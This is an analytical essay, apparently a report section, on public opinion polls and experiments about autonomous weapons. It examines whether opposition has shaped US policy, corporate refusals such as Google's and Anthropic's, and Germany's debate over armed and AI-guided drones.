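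The seriousness of a war can also affect opinion without any mention of what the enemy has built. *Adopting AI* (2023) reports American surveys from 2018 and 2020 that asked about autonomous weapons in several situations. Support was highest when the situation was highly important to national security, averaging 2.31 against 2.03 for autonomous weapons in general. The study suggests that people may set ethical concerns aside when they see a weapon as necessary. A government facing a well-armed adversary could draw on both this effect and the effect of foreign development, but the two can't simply be added together, since a person who hears about Chinese weapons may already be imagining a serious war.

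An appeal to national security doesn't always win majority support, however. ITIF asked whether private AI companies should be allowed to restrict how the government uses their technology, for example by ruling out autonomous weapons, or should have to give the military full access to ensure national security. Of the respondents, 53% said companies should be allowed to restrict it, and 29% chose full military access. Some were no doubt defending private companies more than opposing weapons.

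### Wanting both the weapons and a treaty

*AI on the Battlefield?* found that foreign competition made no difference to support for global cooperation to limit AI in war, even though respondents had become keener on the weapons. A person can consistently support both the weapons and global limits on them.

A voter might most want neither her country nor its adversary to build autonomous weapons. Her second choice would be that only her country builds them, her third that both do, and her last that only the adversary does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will arm if it expects the other to arm. The four outcomes can be scored 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst, and *p* is the probability that the adversary holds back.

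- If her country holds back, her expected score is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*.
- If her country builds, her expected score is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*.

Holding back is better only when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above one half. News that the adversary is already building pushes *p* towards zero, so she now wants her country to build. But an effective treaty would still take her from the outcome in which both build, worth 2, to the one in which neither does, worth 4. That gain does not depend on *p*, so the news gives her no reason to want the treaty less.

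The news might give her a reason to trust the treaty less, because a country that is already building may not stop when it signs. But the news also makes an agreement seem more urgent. These reactions could cancel out in the average, which would also explain why *AI on the Battlefield?* found no change. Or the experiment may have missed a small change. If the researchers divided 2,500 people evenly into three, they could easily have missed a difference of less than about five percentage points between two groups.

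Group averages cannot show that the same people held both views. The University of Maryland's consultation comes closer, since many respondents accepted an argument against a treaty and still backed one. In the same research as its weapons question, Gallup also found majorities for government regulation of AI and for multilateral cooperation. This is weaker evidence because the cooperation was largely with allies and concerned developing AI, whereas an arms treaty has to include the adversary.

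The assurance game does not describe everyone. People who favoured the weapons before any mention of other countries may want their own country to be ahead. Some of them might prefer mutual restraint to a race and so accept a treaty, but they would be tempted to break it if they thought they could get away with it. The people who changed their answers behave more like the voter in the example, and their answers determined which side led in both polls.

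### A hostile enemy and an enemy with autonomous weapons

*Mind over Metal*, the four-country experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, found that support for autonomous weapons did not depend significantly on whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This seems at first to contradict the evidence above.

But *Mind over Metal* varied who the enemy was, not whether the enemy had autonomous weapons. If neither enemy has them, a voter who wants her country to match a foreign arsenal has no more reason to favour using them against an aggressive state than against a terrorist group. The experiment also concerned the use of the weapons, while Brookings and Gallup asked about their development. So the results are compatible, and the experiment is not evidence that people ignore an adversary's weapons programme.

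According to Peace Research Center Prague, the experiment was meant to check a suspicion about earlier research. Most previous experiments had used American respondents, and many had used terrorist targets, which might have inflated approval because few people sympathise with terrorists. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, for example, used a scenario about Boko Haram. The new experiment found no significant difference in four countries, which makes it less likely that the choice of a terrorist enemy produced the earlier results.

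The experiment also bears on why mentioning foreign development raises support for autonomous weapons. If the mention works merely by bringing a hostile government to mind, one would expect an aggressive state to raise support more than a small insurgent group does, but the researchers detected no such difference. That fits the idea that people respond to the prospect of being outmatched, but only loosely, because both versions of the scenario contained a dangerous enemy. To separate the explanations, the researchers would have needed a group that read about no enemy, or about an enemy with autonomous weapons.

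The four kinds of reasoning that Horowitz and Maxey distinguish suggest whose opposition is likely to weaken. People who believe that no machine should ever decide to kill have no reason to change their minds when China builds one. Neither do people who worry only about civilian deaths, since a Chinese programme does not make American weapons any more accurate. The programme matters most to people who judge weapons by their military results, and to those who have moral doubts but give national defence more weight. This is a prediction from the theory, because Horowitz and Maxey tested whether their categories describe how people reason, but not how people in each category respond to an adversary's programme.

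### Carpenter's objection to leading questions

Horowitz concluded from his 2016 experiment that it was "too early" to argue that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience under the Martens Clause, because public opinion still changed with the framing of the question. Carpenter, whose survey he had set out to extend, objected on Duck of Minerva.

She objected partly to Horowitz's method. Pollsters can get almost any answer by asking leading questions, she argued, which is why professional survey firms advise against priming respondents at all when the aim is to find out what they already think. Horowitz had tested only considerations in the weapons' favour, although her own respondents had volunteered worries he could have used, including civilian deaths and a greater likelihood of war. She thought he would have protested if she had told people that the weapons would run out of control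 or massacre civilians, and had then reported overwhelming opposition. She cited Sarah Kreps's research on drones, which found that polls had inflated public support by building in the assumptions that strikes were legal and effective.

Carpenter's deeper objection was that Horowitz had measured what people would accept for practical reasons rather than their conscience, meaning what they think is right. His survey had told them that the weapon was necessary and effective. Carpenter made a comparison with torture, which some people say they would support when told that a bomb is about to explode and that torture will work, though that does not show that they think it is right. Research by Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and others had found that most Americans remained opposed to torture throughout the Bush presidency, even when they read such scenarios. In a comment beneath Horowitz's reply,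 Carpenter said that he had in effect asked people to turn off their consciences long enough to answer.

She also argued that his data supported her position, since 50% of respondents remained "strongly opposed" after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. But that figure is higher than the 48% she gives for opposition without any context, even though she accepts that the context made people less averse. The two numbers probably come from different questions, so subtracting one from the other would be a mistake.

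Horowitz replied that he had tested whether context changes attitudes, and had not claimed to measure the public conscience. Carpenter agreed that context does change attitudes. He said he chose favourable contexts because her survey had already shown opposition, so the informative test was whether anything could reduce it. If people had stayed opposed after reading that the weapons worked better and protected troops, he argued, that would have been especially strong evidence for her view. He expected that describing the weapons as worse than the alternatives would increase opposition, and thought somebody should test this.

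Horowitz also doubted that any question is neutral. Even a plain question about autonomous weapons mixes views on autonomy with views on weapons. Open-ended questions favour eloquent people, and many people cannot easily put a moral feeling into words. Most people know little about the subject and may not have a settled opinion for a survey to measure. They form one by listening to politicians, military officers and campaigners, and an experiment can imitate that process, unlike a bare question.

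He pointed out that the Martens Clause does not limit conscience to beliefs that ignore consequences. A person may conclude that a weapon is right because of what it would achieve. Carpenter could accept this when the consequence was saving civilian lives. She called the belief that autonomous weapons would spare civilians a moral argument for them, though few supporters in her survey gave that reason.

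Carpenter's objection is legally persuasive. The law of war forbids some acts, such as deliberately attacking civilians, even when the enemy commits them, so a willingness to match an enemy's weapons is poor evidence of what people think is right. She conceded that it might be too early to invoke the clause for other reasons, including the lack of surveys from outside the United States. But her comparison with torture is now harder to sustain. She had pointed to a majority that held firm under pressure, but in Gallup's 2025 poll opposition fell to 32% when respondents considered other nations' weapons. She could still reply that Gallup asked what the country should do, and that people sometimes support what they believe is wrong.

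The argument that public opposition gives adversaries an advantage depends less on whether people have moral qualms about the weapons than on whether they would let their government build them. Horowitz's approach is more useful here, because a government that wants to build them will certainly tell voters about Russia and China. He warned campaigners that the public conscience might not show itself when a society decides.

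Carpenter's complaint about one-sided questions still applies to Horowitz, as well as to Brookings and Gallup. Voters in a real debate would also hear about accidents, dead civilians and machines that their own commanders could not stop. Respondents in the Maryland consultation heard both sides, but they were not asked what they would want if the adversary stayed outside the treaty, so no poll or experiment described here presents both sides and includes that question.

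### The missing European experiments

The evidence that people respond to foreign development comes entirely from Americans. In Europe, Jungherr and colleagues found that greater distrust of Russia was associated with more support for military AI, but this correlation cannot show that a Russian weapons programme would change anyone's mind. *Mind over Metal* included Germany but did not vary what the enemy had. Few European experiments have told only some respondents that Russia is building autonomous weapons.

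Europeans may respond differently from Americans. Alparone et al. (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, ran survey experiments in Italy, Poland and Germany and found that the physical risk to soldiers did not significantly affect support for drone strikes compared with conventional operations. In Horowitz's experiment, protecting troops was one of the considerations that raised American support for autonomous weapons. The two studies covered different weapons, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a consideration that moves Americans may not move Italians or Poles.

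Whether most people stayed opposed would depend on the size of the shift. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 68% of Germans and 56% of Britons opposed autonomous weapons. If news about Russia lowered opposition in both countries by 15 points, about the size of the drop in the American polls, 53% of Germans would still be opposed but only 41% of Britons. This is a rough estimate, because Ipsos asked a different question and nobody knows whether opposition would fall by 15 points in either country.

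Europeans would probably also hear about American autonomous weapons before, or together with, Russian ones. Since news of allied programmes raised support in the United States, it might also raise support in Europe, where many countries depend on American protection. It might equally persuade some people that their own country does not need to build the weapons because an ally already has them. To find out, an experiment would have to vary news of American weapons and news of Russian weapons separately.

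American research also has gaps. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on how the degree of autonomy affects support for using force, trust in the weapons, and blame for drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. They varied what the American weapon could do, and other studies have varied whether foreign countries were developing one. In a real war, voters would judge both at once, possibly after an enemy's autonomous weapon had killed their own country's soldiers. Those deaths would be a much stronger stimulus than a sentence about foreign development, and opposition might fall further than it did in the polls. It might also rise, if the deaths convinced people that nobody should have such weapons.

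These studies also never told respondents that an adversary had held back. If many people see this as an assurance game, credible news of Russian or Chinese restraint should reduce support for building the weapons, just as news of development increases it. That result would be useful to campaigners, who can do little if mentions of a rival only make the public more permissive. If the public also responds to restraint, governments would have a domestic reason to seek it.

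## Has public opposition changed what the United States builds?

There is no public record of the Pentagon cancelling an autonomous weapon because voters disliked it, and American drone programmes have grown under presidents of both parties. Public opposition may have influenced how American officials describe and review autonomous weapons. Two technology companies have declined military work over objections to it, but the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

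Public opinion could affect a weapons programme in three ways. Elected leaders and their officials may avoid decisions that they expect voters to punish. Military officers may adjust their advice. Companies and their workers may refuse to supply the technology, and then a government that wants the weapon may struggle to get it.

### Do officials and officers respond to polls?

Researchers have tested the first two routes by telling people in authority what the public thinks and seeing whether their answers change. Chu and Recchia (2022) found that members of the British Parliament shifted their views on international issues after seeing opinion data, according to *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026). *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies* describes a related experiment in Israel, where members of parliament were more willing to use force if they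 learned that the public favoured it.

Lin-Greenberg (2021) studied the unelected people who advise politicians, a group most earlier research had overlooked. According to Allison and colleagues' summary, military officers became wary of recommending force when the public opposed it.

The experiment closest to a dispute about a particular weapon is about nuclear strikes. In *Atomic Responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) surveyed British parliamentarians and government employees in policy roles in Britain and the United States. Participants read three scenarios in which the researchers varied how much of the public supported a nuclear strike.

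In the first scenario, Iran had attacked with chemical weapons. Participants who read that the public favoured a nuclear response were significantly more likely to endorse one themselves and to believe that their country would order it. In the second, North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon. Public support influenced British officials but had no statistically significant effect on American officials or British parliamentarians, according to Peace Research Center Prague. In the third, India and Pakistan were in conflict, and all the groups found India's nuclear threats more credible when the Indian public backed them.

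Smetana and colleagues suggest that other considerations take over once an enemy has broken the taboo on nuclear use. If officials think about autonomous weapons the same way, public opposition would restrain them less once an adversary had used such weapons. The comparison is loose, because a nuclear attack is a far greater shock than the appearance of a new kind of drone.

None of these experiments covered autonomous weapons or the purchase of any weapon. A leader who orders a strike makes a single, visible decision and knows that voters will judge it, whereas buying a weapon takes years and involves budget lines and technical requirements that few voters see. Participants were also clearly told what the public wanted, while an official working on drone software has to guess and may guess wrong. The experiments make the first two routes plausible, but they probably overstate how much public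 opinion matters in procurement.

Public influence through military officers would also be hard to recognise. Active-duty troops were the most opposed group in Carpenter's 2013 survey, so an officer who advises against an autonomous weapon may be expressing a professional opinion that the public did not influence.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defence Secretary Ash Carter signed in November 2012 and the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. The directive sets conditions and requires a review, but it doesn't ban the weapons or require a human in the loop.

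According to the Department of Defense's summary, the 2023 version of its directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in any use of force. The weapons must also perform reliably in realistic tests, and anyone who authorises or operates them must follow the law of war, the weapons' safety rules and the mission's rules of engagement. The same conditions apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

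The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

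Public opposition had little to do with the original version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). Carter signed it two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, too soon for the report to have prompted it, and before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had launched publicly. The directive's stated purpose was to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Commanders would want that regardless of public opinion, because a weapon that picks the wrong target may kill their own troops. Officials may also have expected the public to object eventually, but an interest in reliable weapons is enough to explain the directive.

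The Pentagon faced a well-organised campaign against autonomous weapons when it revised the directive in 2023, but Horowitz, then still at the Pentagon, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24, and the Pentagon added ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions a programme must pass and a working group to guide programmes through the process. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that these additions made approval easier to understand without imposing any major new limit.

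The review could still stop weapons without the public knowing. The Pentagon told reporters in 2023 that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Without a list of approvals and refusals, outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviewers are. A programme manager might also avoid the review by keeping an operator in charge of each attack, and then there would be no refusal to record. In that case the directive would have changed what the United States builds, but it would still be unclear how much public opinion contributed.

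In June 2026, President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (NSPM-11) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that to keep up with advances in AI. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. NSPM-11 also called for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but required AI systems to respect the chain of command.

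Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later to object to the haste (Gallego, 2026). He warned that weaker testing could lead to attacks on American troops and on civilians in countries that host them. Host governments might then stop American forces from using their bases or airspace, which would give adversaries a reason to trick a badly tested weapon into such an attack. The letter did not mention American voters or polls, and the public reaction he worried about was abroad. Even a politician who wanted to keep the safeguards evidently expected military arguments to carry more weight with the Pentagon.

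As far as the public record shows, opposition has at most influenced the wording of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The phrase "human judgment" reassures people who want a person in control, but the Pentagon can meet that requirement without having anyone approve each attack.

### Replicator and the programmes that followed

The clearest test of the first route is whether governments that knew the polls still funded these weapons. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that the programme was meant to field thousands of relatively cheap, AI-enabled vehicles by 2026. Officials insisted that humans would remain in control, but experts expected faster data processing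 and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles.

Replicator missed its target. According to press reports in 2025, deliveries numbered in the hundreds, and the program fell short because of unreliable designs, high costs, slow production and trouble finding software to coordinate different drones. None of these problems came from public opposition. The work passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body associated with Special Operations Command.

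The Trump administration has since expanded the effort. In mid-2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems, reporting directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

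Congress could obstruct this plan, because a new command of this kind needs legal authorisation. The memo that Vincent obtained says that if Congress does not pass legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". It describes the command's mission in terms of scale, speed and winning the "cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheaper ones.

These programmes are weaker evidence than their names suggest, because "autonomous" in a Pentagon title often means only that nobody is on board. Many of the drones will have a pilot on the ground who chooses each target, so people who oppose autonomous weapons might not object to these drones. The Pentagon publishes too little to show how many of them can select and attack targets by themselves.

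Public opinion has not kept the United States from buying the aircraft, boats and software on which autonomous weapons depend. Once the armed forces have thousands of drones that can recognise targets, removing the need for an operator's approval may take only a software update and a new order. Officials have also justified the spending by pointing to China, and mentioning foreign weapons reversed the majority in Gallup's 2025 poll. A president who expected voters to object could therefore make the same argument.

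### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly funded these weapons and required reports on them. A defence law passed in December 2024 requires annual reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A July 2025 budget law set aside billions of dollars for drones and other low-cost weapons.

The most detailed attempt to regulate autonomous weapons came in June 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the Pentagon directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by itself. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would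 collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Other Democrats introduced several proposals in the same weeks. That much activity suggests that politicians saw some advantage in being associated with human control, as they would if they were anticipating how voters would react. But they had also just watched the dispute over Anthropic, described below, and the two influences are impossible to separate.

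The draft contains no ban outside its nuclear provision. The same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons and recommended a command for robotic and autonomous systems. The draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

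The Senate draft also requires less human control than most of the public wants. In a March 2026 poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, 73% said military policy should require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill. That would keep a human in the loop, whereas the draft would require only a human on the loop. Public opinion may have helped put limits on the agenda, but the committee chose limits that the armed forces could accept without giving up the weapons.

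### Google and Project Maven

The third route is through engineers at the civilian companies that modern military AI relies on, and it doesn't depend on a government's willingness to listen. These engineers can often find other jobs, and their opinions differ from the general public's.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In autumn 2019, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Asked what they would do if their organisation decided to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

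Researchers also considered managing the risks of US–China competition in AI less important than the American public did, rating it 1.8 out of 3 compared with the public's 2.5. Researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the American military at 0.7 out of 3, less than half the public's score. Arguments about competition with China that persuade voters may therefore have much less effect on the people who write the software.

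Only 17% of the researchers Zhang and colleagues contacted took part in their survey, and those with strong views may have been more willing to answer. It is also easier to say in a survey that you would resign than to do it. They surveyed researchers before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the figures may be out of date.

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's role in Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in video from military drones. Google decided not to renew the contract, which ended in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

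Project Maven continued without Google. Other companies, notably the data-analysis firm Palantir, took over much of the work, and the armed forces now use the system widely. The protesting employees changed what Google built, at least for several years, and may have slowed the project while the Pentagon found replacements. Since Maven is not an autonomous weapon, the protest also shows that technology workers may object to military AI that is far less autonomous than a machine that kills without human approval.

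In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles, less than seven years after making it. In a post explaining the change, Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika pointed to worldwide competition for leadership in AI and said that democracies should lead its development. Their reasoning is close to the strategic argument about Russia and China, applied to a company. Because the pledge was company policy, Google could drop it without a vote or a change in the law.

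### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A year later another company refused, this time over autonomous weapons themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had agreed to a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. It would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to seek contracts permitting any lawful use, and in late February he gave Anthropic a deadline to accept those terms.

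The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He argued that existing AI was not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons and that using it that way would endanger soldiers and civilians. But he said such weapons might one day prove important for national defence. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values.

Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in using AI for illegal surveillance or for weapons that operated without human involvement. They objected to a private company deciding which lawful military operations its product could support. They argued that elected leaders and the law should set those limits, and that commanders could not depend on a supplier that might withhold its technology in a crisis. Both the Pentagon and Anthropic, which feared what a government might do with the technology, could thus claim to be defending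 democratic control.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The label is meant for suppliers whose products an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on American systems. Rocco (2026) reports in *New Poll* that a bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate the designation.

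Anthropic sued. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures and found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts. Both rulings were preliminary and concerned the government's treatment of a supplier. Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use autonomous weapons.

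OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day of the deadline, saying it shared Anthropic's concerns and had written protections into the contract. The weapons passage OpenAI published barred the Pentagon from using the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. But Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve each attack. As worded, the contract would protect only as much as the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

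The White House then turned its position in the dispute into general policy. NSPM-11, the June memorandum, ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memorandum also barred companies from disabling models the military had already deployed. A company that wants to set such limits now risks losing all its federal business.

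### What the public thought of the dispute

Two organisations polled Americans during the dispute, both through the survey company Morning Consult. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey taken two days before the deadline. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) followed just over a week after the deadline. Americans for Responsible Innovation was hardly neutral, since its president, Brad Carson, had signed the letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's decision.

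| | ITIF | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Date and sample | 25 February 2026, 1,976 adults | 6–8 March 2026, 2,200 adults |
| Human control | 79% say a human should always make the final decision before lethal force | 73% say policy should require an operator's approval |
| Weapons that act alone | 21% favour developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons | 29% would allow AI weapons to decide alone to kill, 57% would not |
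| Companies that set limits | 53% would allow limits, 29% would require full military access | 41% would negotiate, 28% would compel or ban the company, 31% are unsure |

The two polls found similar support for human control, and in ITIF's poll that support was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans. But the questions were easy to agree with, because neither mentioned a possible drawback of requiring a human decision, such as a drone becoming useless when the enemy jams its radio link. When ITIF mentioned enemies, 71% agreed that the United States should research AI-controlled weapons to defend itself, even if it chose not to deploy them.

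Opinion about Anthropic was less clear. In ITIF's poll, 58% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans would let companies restrict how their technology is used. Among people who had heard of the dispute, 50% called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35% called it necessary for national security. The March question had no option to accept the company's refusal, so the 41% who chose "negotiate limits or safeguards" may include both people who sided with the company and people who wanted it to give way.

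In ITIF's poll, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute and only 12% had heard a lot. That low awareness helps explain how an administration could punish a company for a position that most voters seemed to share. Officials have less reason to fear voters who haven't noticed a decision, or who agree with a principle but care more about prices or immigration when they vote.

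Anthropic's refusal did not stop any known autonomous weapon. Claude is a general-purpose model that analyses text and images, and drone makers such as Anduril use their own software to find targets. The refusal kept Claude out of a possible future use, and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic. Because the refusal was so public, it also had a political effect, making autonomous weapons a national news story a few months before senators wrote their bills.

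Companies would have more power if the Pentagon had no other supplier, which would require all the leading developers to refuse together or one of them to have a model the others could not match. Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026 both had competitors willing to take the work. Defence companies founded to build weapons also attract engineers who want to build them, so a protest at a general technology company may only lead the Pentagon to give its next contract to one of those companies.

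## Has public opposition changed what European countries build?

Germany went without armed drones for most of a decade because enough of its politicians objected to them. There is no comparable case on the public record in the United States. However, the drones had human pilots, so they were not autonomous weapons, and the decisive objections came from members of one party more than from voters at large. Germany has since bought armed drones and then thousands of AI-guided ones, though it still says it rejects weapons beyond human control. Britain has resisted new law on autonomous weapons, and Belgium's parliament has asked for a ban on them.

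### The German dispute over armed drones

Germans have argued about arming drones since 2014, according to the German defence ministry (BMVg 2020). In 2018 a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats (SPD) agreed to lease the Israeli Heron TP drone until a European one was ready (quoted in Frey 2021). Parliament would decide separately whether to arm it, after a legal and ethical review.

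A crew on the ground controls the Heron TP drone. The ministry promised that commanders would release its weapons through a multi-stage procedure, that crews would normally work near the area of operations, and that they could abort an attack at any time. Draft rules in Forum DL21's *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen* (2020) required approval from a military decision-maker, usually a staff officer or above, with a legal adviser present, except in self-defence. The more likely civilian casualties were, the more senior the decision-maker had to be. Autonomy came into the dispute mainly because opponents feared that armed drones would lead to autonomous ones.

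In November 2020 the ministry drafted a resolution to buy missiles for the drones. The SPD's defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, had asked for it, and its parliamentary leader, Rolf Mützenich, had agreed. *Armed drones German Social Democrats in the catapult seat* (2020) reports that the two had badly misjudged their party. SPD legislators and members signed an open letter, and two state party conferences voted against armed drones. The party's co-leader, Norbert Walter-Borjans, then opposed the purchase, calling the line between defending soldiers' lives and "killing with a joystick" extremely thin (DW, *No armed drones for the German army*, 2020). Mützenich changed sides, the SPD withheld its consent, and Felgentreu announced his resignation as spokesman, according to World BEYOND War's *German Government Coalition In Turmoil* (2020).

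Supporters of buying armed drones complained that German soldiers in Afghanistan and Mali had watched through unarmed drones as insurgents attacked their camps and patrols, and could only call for a fighter jet and wait. Opponents thought of the American targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen. In *Keine Bewaffnung von Drohnen*, a motion from the Greens, Göring-Eckardt and Hofreiter (2020) argued that states had mostly used armed drones illegally, and asked the government neither to buy nor to use them.

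### Voters, party members, money and the constitution

Pollsters had found that about seven in ten Germans opposed autonomous weapons, but those polls did not cover piloted drones. The SPD changed its position under pressure from activists and regional delegates, who are a small and unusually political part of the public. They drew on an existing unease. SpaceWar notes that any military action remains sensitive in a country that started two world wars. But parties with very different voters disagreed, with the Free Democrats and the far-right AfD supporting armed drones and the Greens and the Left opposing them, so it is hard to treat the refusal as simply the will of the German people.

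Cost explains very little, since the same SPD had approved millions of euros in the next year's budget for the Eurodrone, which Airbus was developing and which would carry weapons. DW concluded then that armed German drones were "only a matter of time".

The constitution did not forbid armed drones, but it gives the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, unusual power over the armed forces. Every armed deployment needs a parliamentary mandate, and the budget committee has to approve large purchases. A junior coalition partner could therefore block a weapon that the defence minister, the chancellor's party and much of the opposition wanted. Activists opposed to an American drone have nobody in a comparable position to pressure.

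The refusal also did fairly little to weaken Germany against Russia. Anja Dahlmann, a drone expert at a Berlin think tank, told DW that small, slow drones were useful against insurgents but would not last long in contested airspace and were not needed for national defence. The refusal may have put German soldiers in Mali at greater risk, but it is poor evidence that public opposition gave a well-armed adversary an advantage.

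### From refusal to approval

The dates only partly support the view that Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed Germany's position on armed drones. On 12 October 2021, four months before the invasion, an SPD working group concluded that parliament could consider arming drones to protect soldiers abroad (SPD 2021). Two members dissented. The group's conditions included a ban on extrajudicial killings, a published concept for using the drones, explicit permission in each parliamentary mandate, and a "categorical rejection" of fully automated drones and other lethal autonomous weapons. Only people in the area of operations could decide to use a weapon, since they could judge the danger to soldiers and civilians for themselves.

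After winning the 2021 election, the SPD formed a government with the Greens and the Free Democrats. Their coalition agreement allowed armed drones under conditions. In *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (FIfF-Kommunikation, 2021), AI researchers had urged the parties not to allow them, and the SPD's youth wing protested at a party conference that December. According to press reports collected by Rassbach in *Presseberichte über die Debatte über Bewaffnung von Drohnen*, the youth wing made the party leadership promise further discussion.

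The invasion cut that discussion short. Three days after it began, Chancellor Olaf Scholz told parliament that Germany would go ahead with the armed Heron. Overt Defense's *German Government Agrees On Drone Munition Procurement* (2022) reports that the coalition agreed in April 2022 to spend €152 million on 140 missiles, 60 for training and 80 for operations. The Greens, who had asked parliament to reject armed drones sixteen months earlier, were now part of the government buying the missiles. The parties had largely made the decision before the invasion, so the war probably explains how quickly and quietly it went through better than it explains the decision itself.

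### Thousands of AI-guided drones

Loitering munitions are drones that circle an area and then destroy themselves by crashing into a target. Germany signed its first two contracts for them in 2025, according to Resilience Media's *Germany acquires loitering munitions as drone doctrine evolves*. Table.Media's *AI in the military* (2025) reported that the armed forces still had no strategy for using AI that September.

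On 25 February 2026, the Bundestag's budget committee approved a large order of drones from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark Defence. Connor and Shelton (2026), in *Germany news*, put the initial contracts at about €536 million. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* lists 4,300 of Helsing's HX-2 and 2,200 of Stark's Virtus, within a framework worth up to €4.4 billion by 2029. The committee capped purchases at €1 billion per manufacturer and reserved the right to approve anything further. The first drones are for the German brigade in Lithuania, which is supposed to have them working in 2027.

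The Christian Democrats and the SPD voted for the order. The Greens and the Left criticised it, but much of their criticism concerned Peter Thiel, an American investor in Stark who has funded far-right candidates. Pflüger (2026), an anti-militarist writer, complained just before the vote that hardly anybody was debating the principle any more. He wrote that the ethical conditions that had dominated the argument in 2020 and 2021 had disappeared, and that the public was instead discussing whether the drones worked.

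He has a point about the silence, but the SPD had written its conditions for missions like the one in Mali, and a brigade that would defend NATO territory against Russia is a different case. People who feared remote-controlled killings in distant countries could accept the Lithuanian drones without contradicting themselves.

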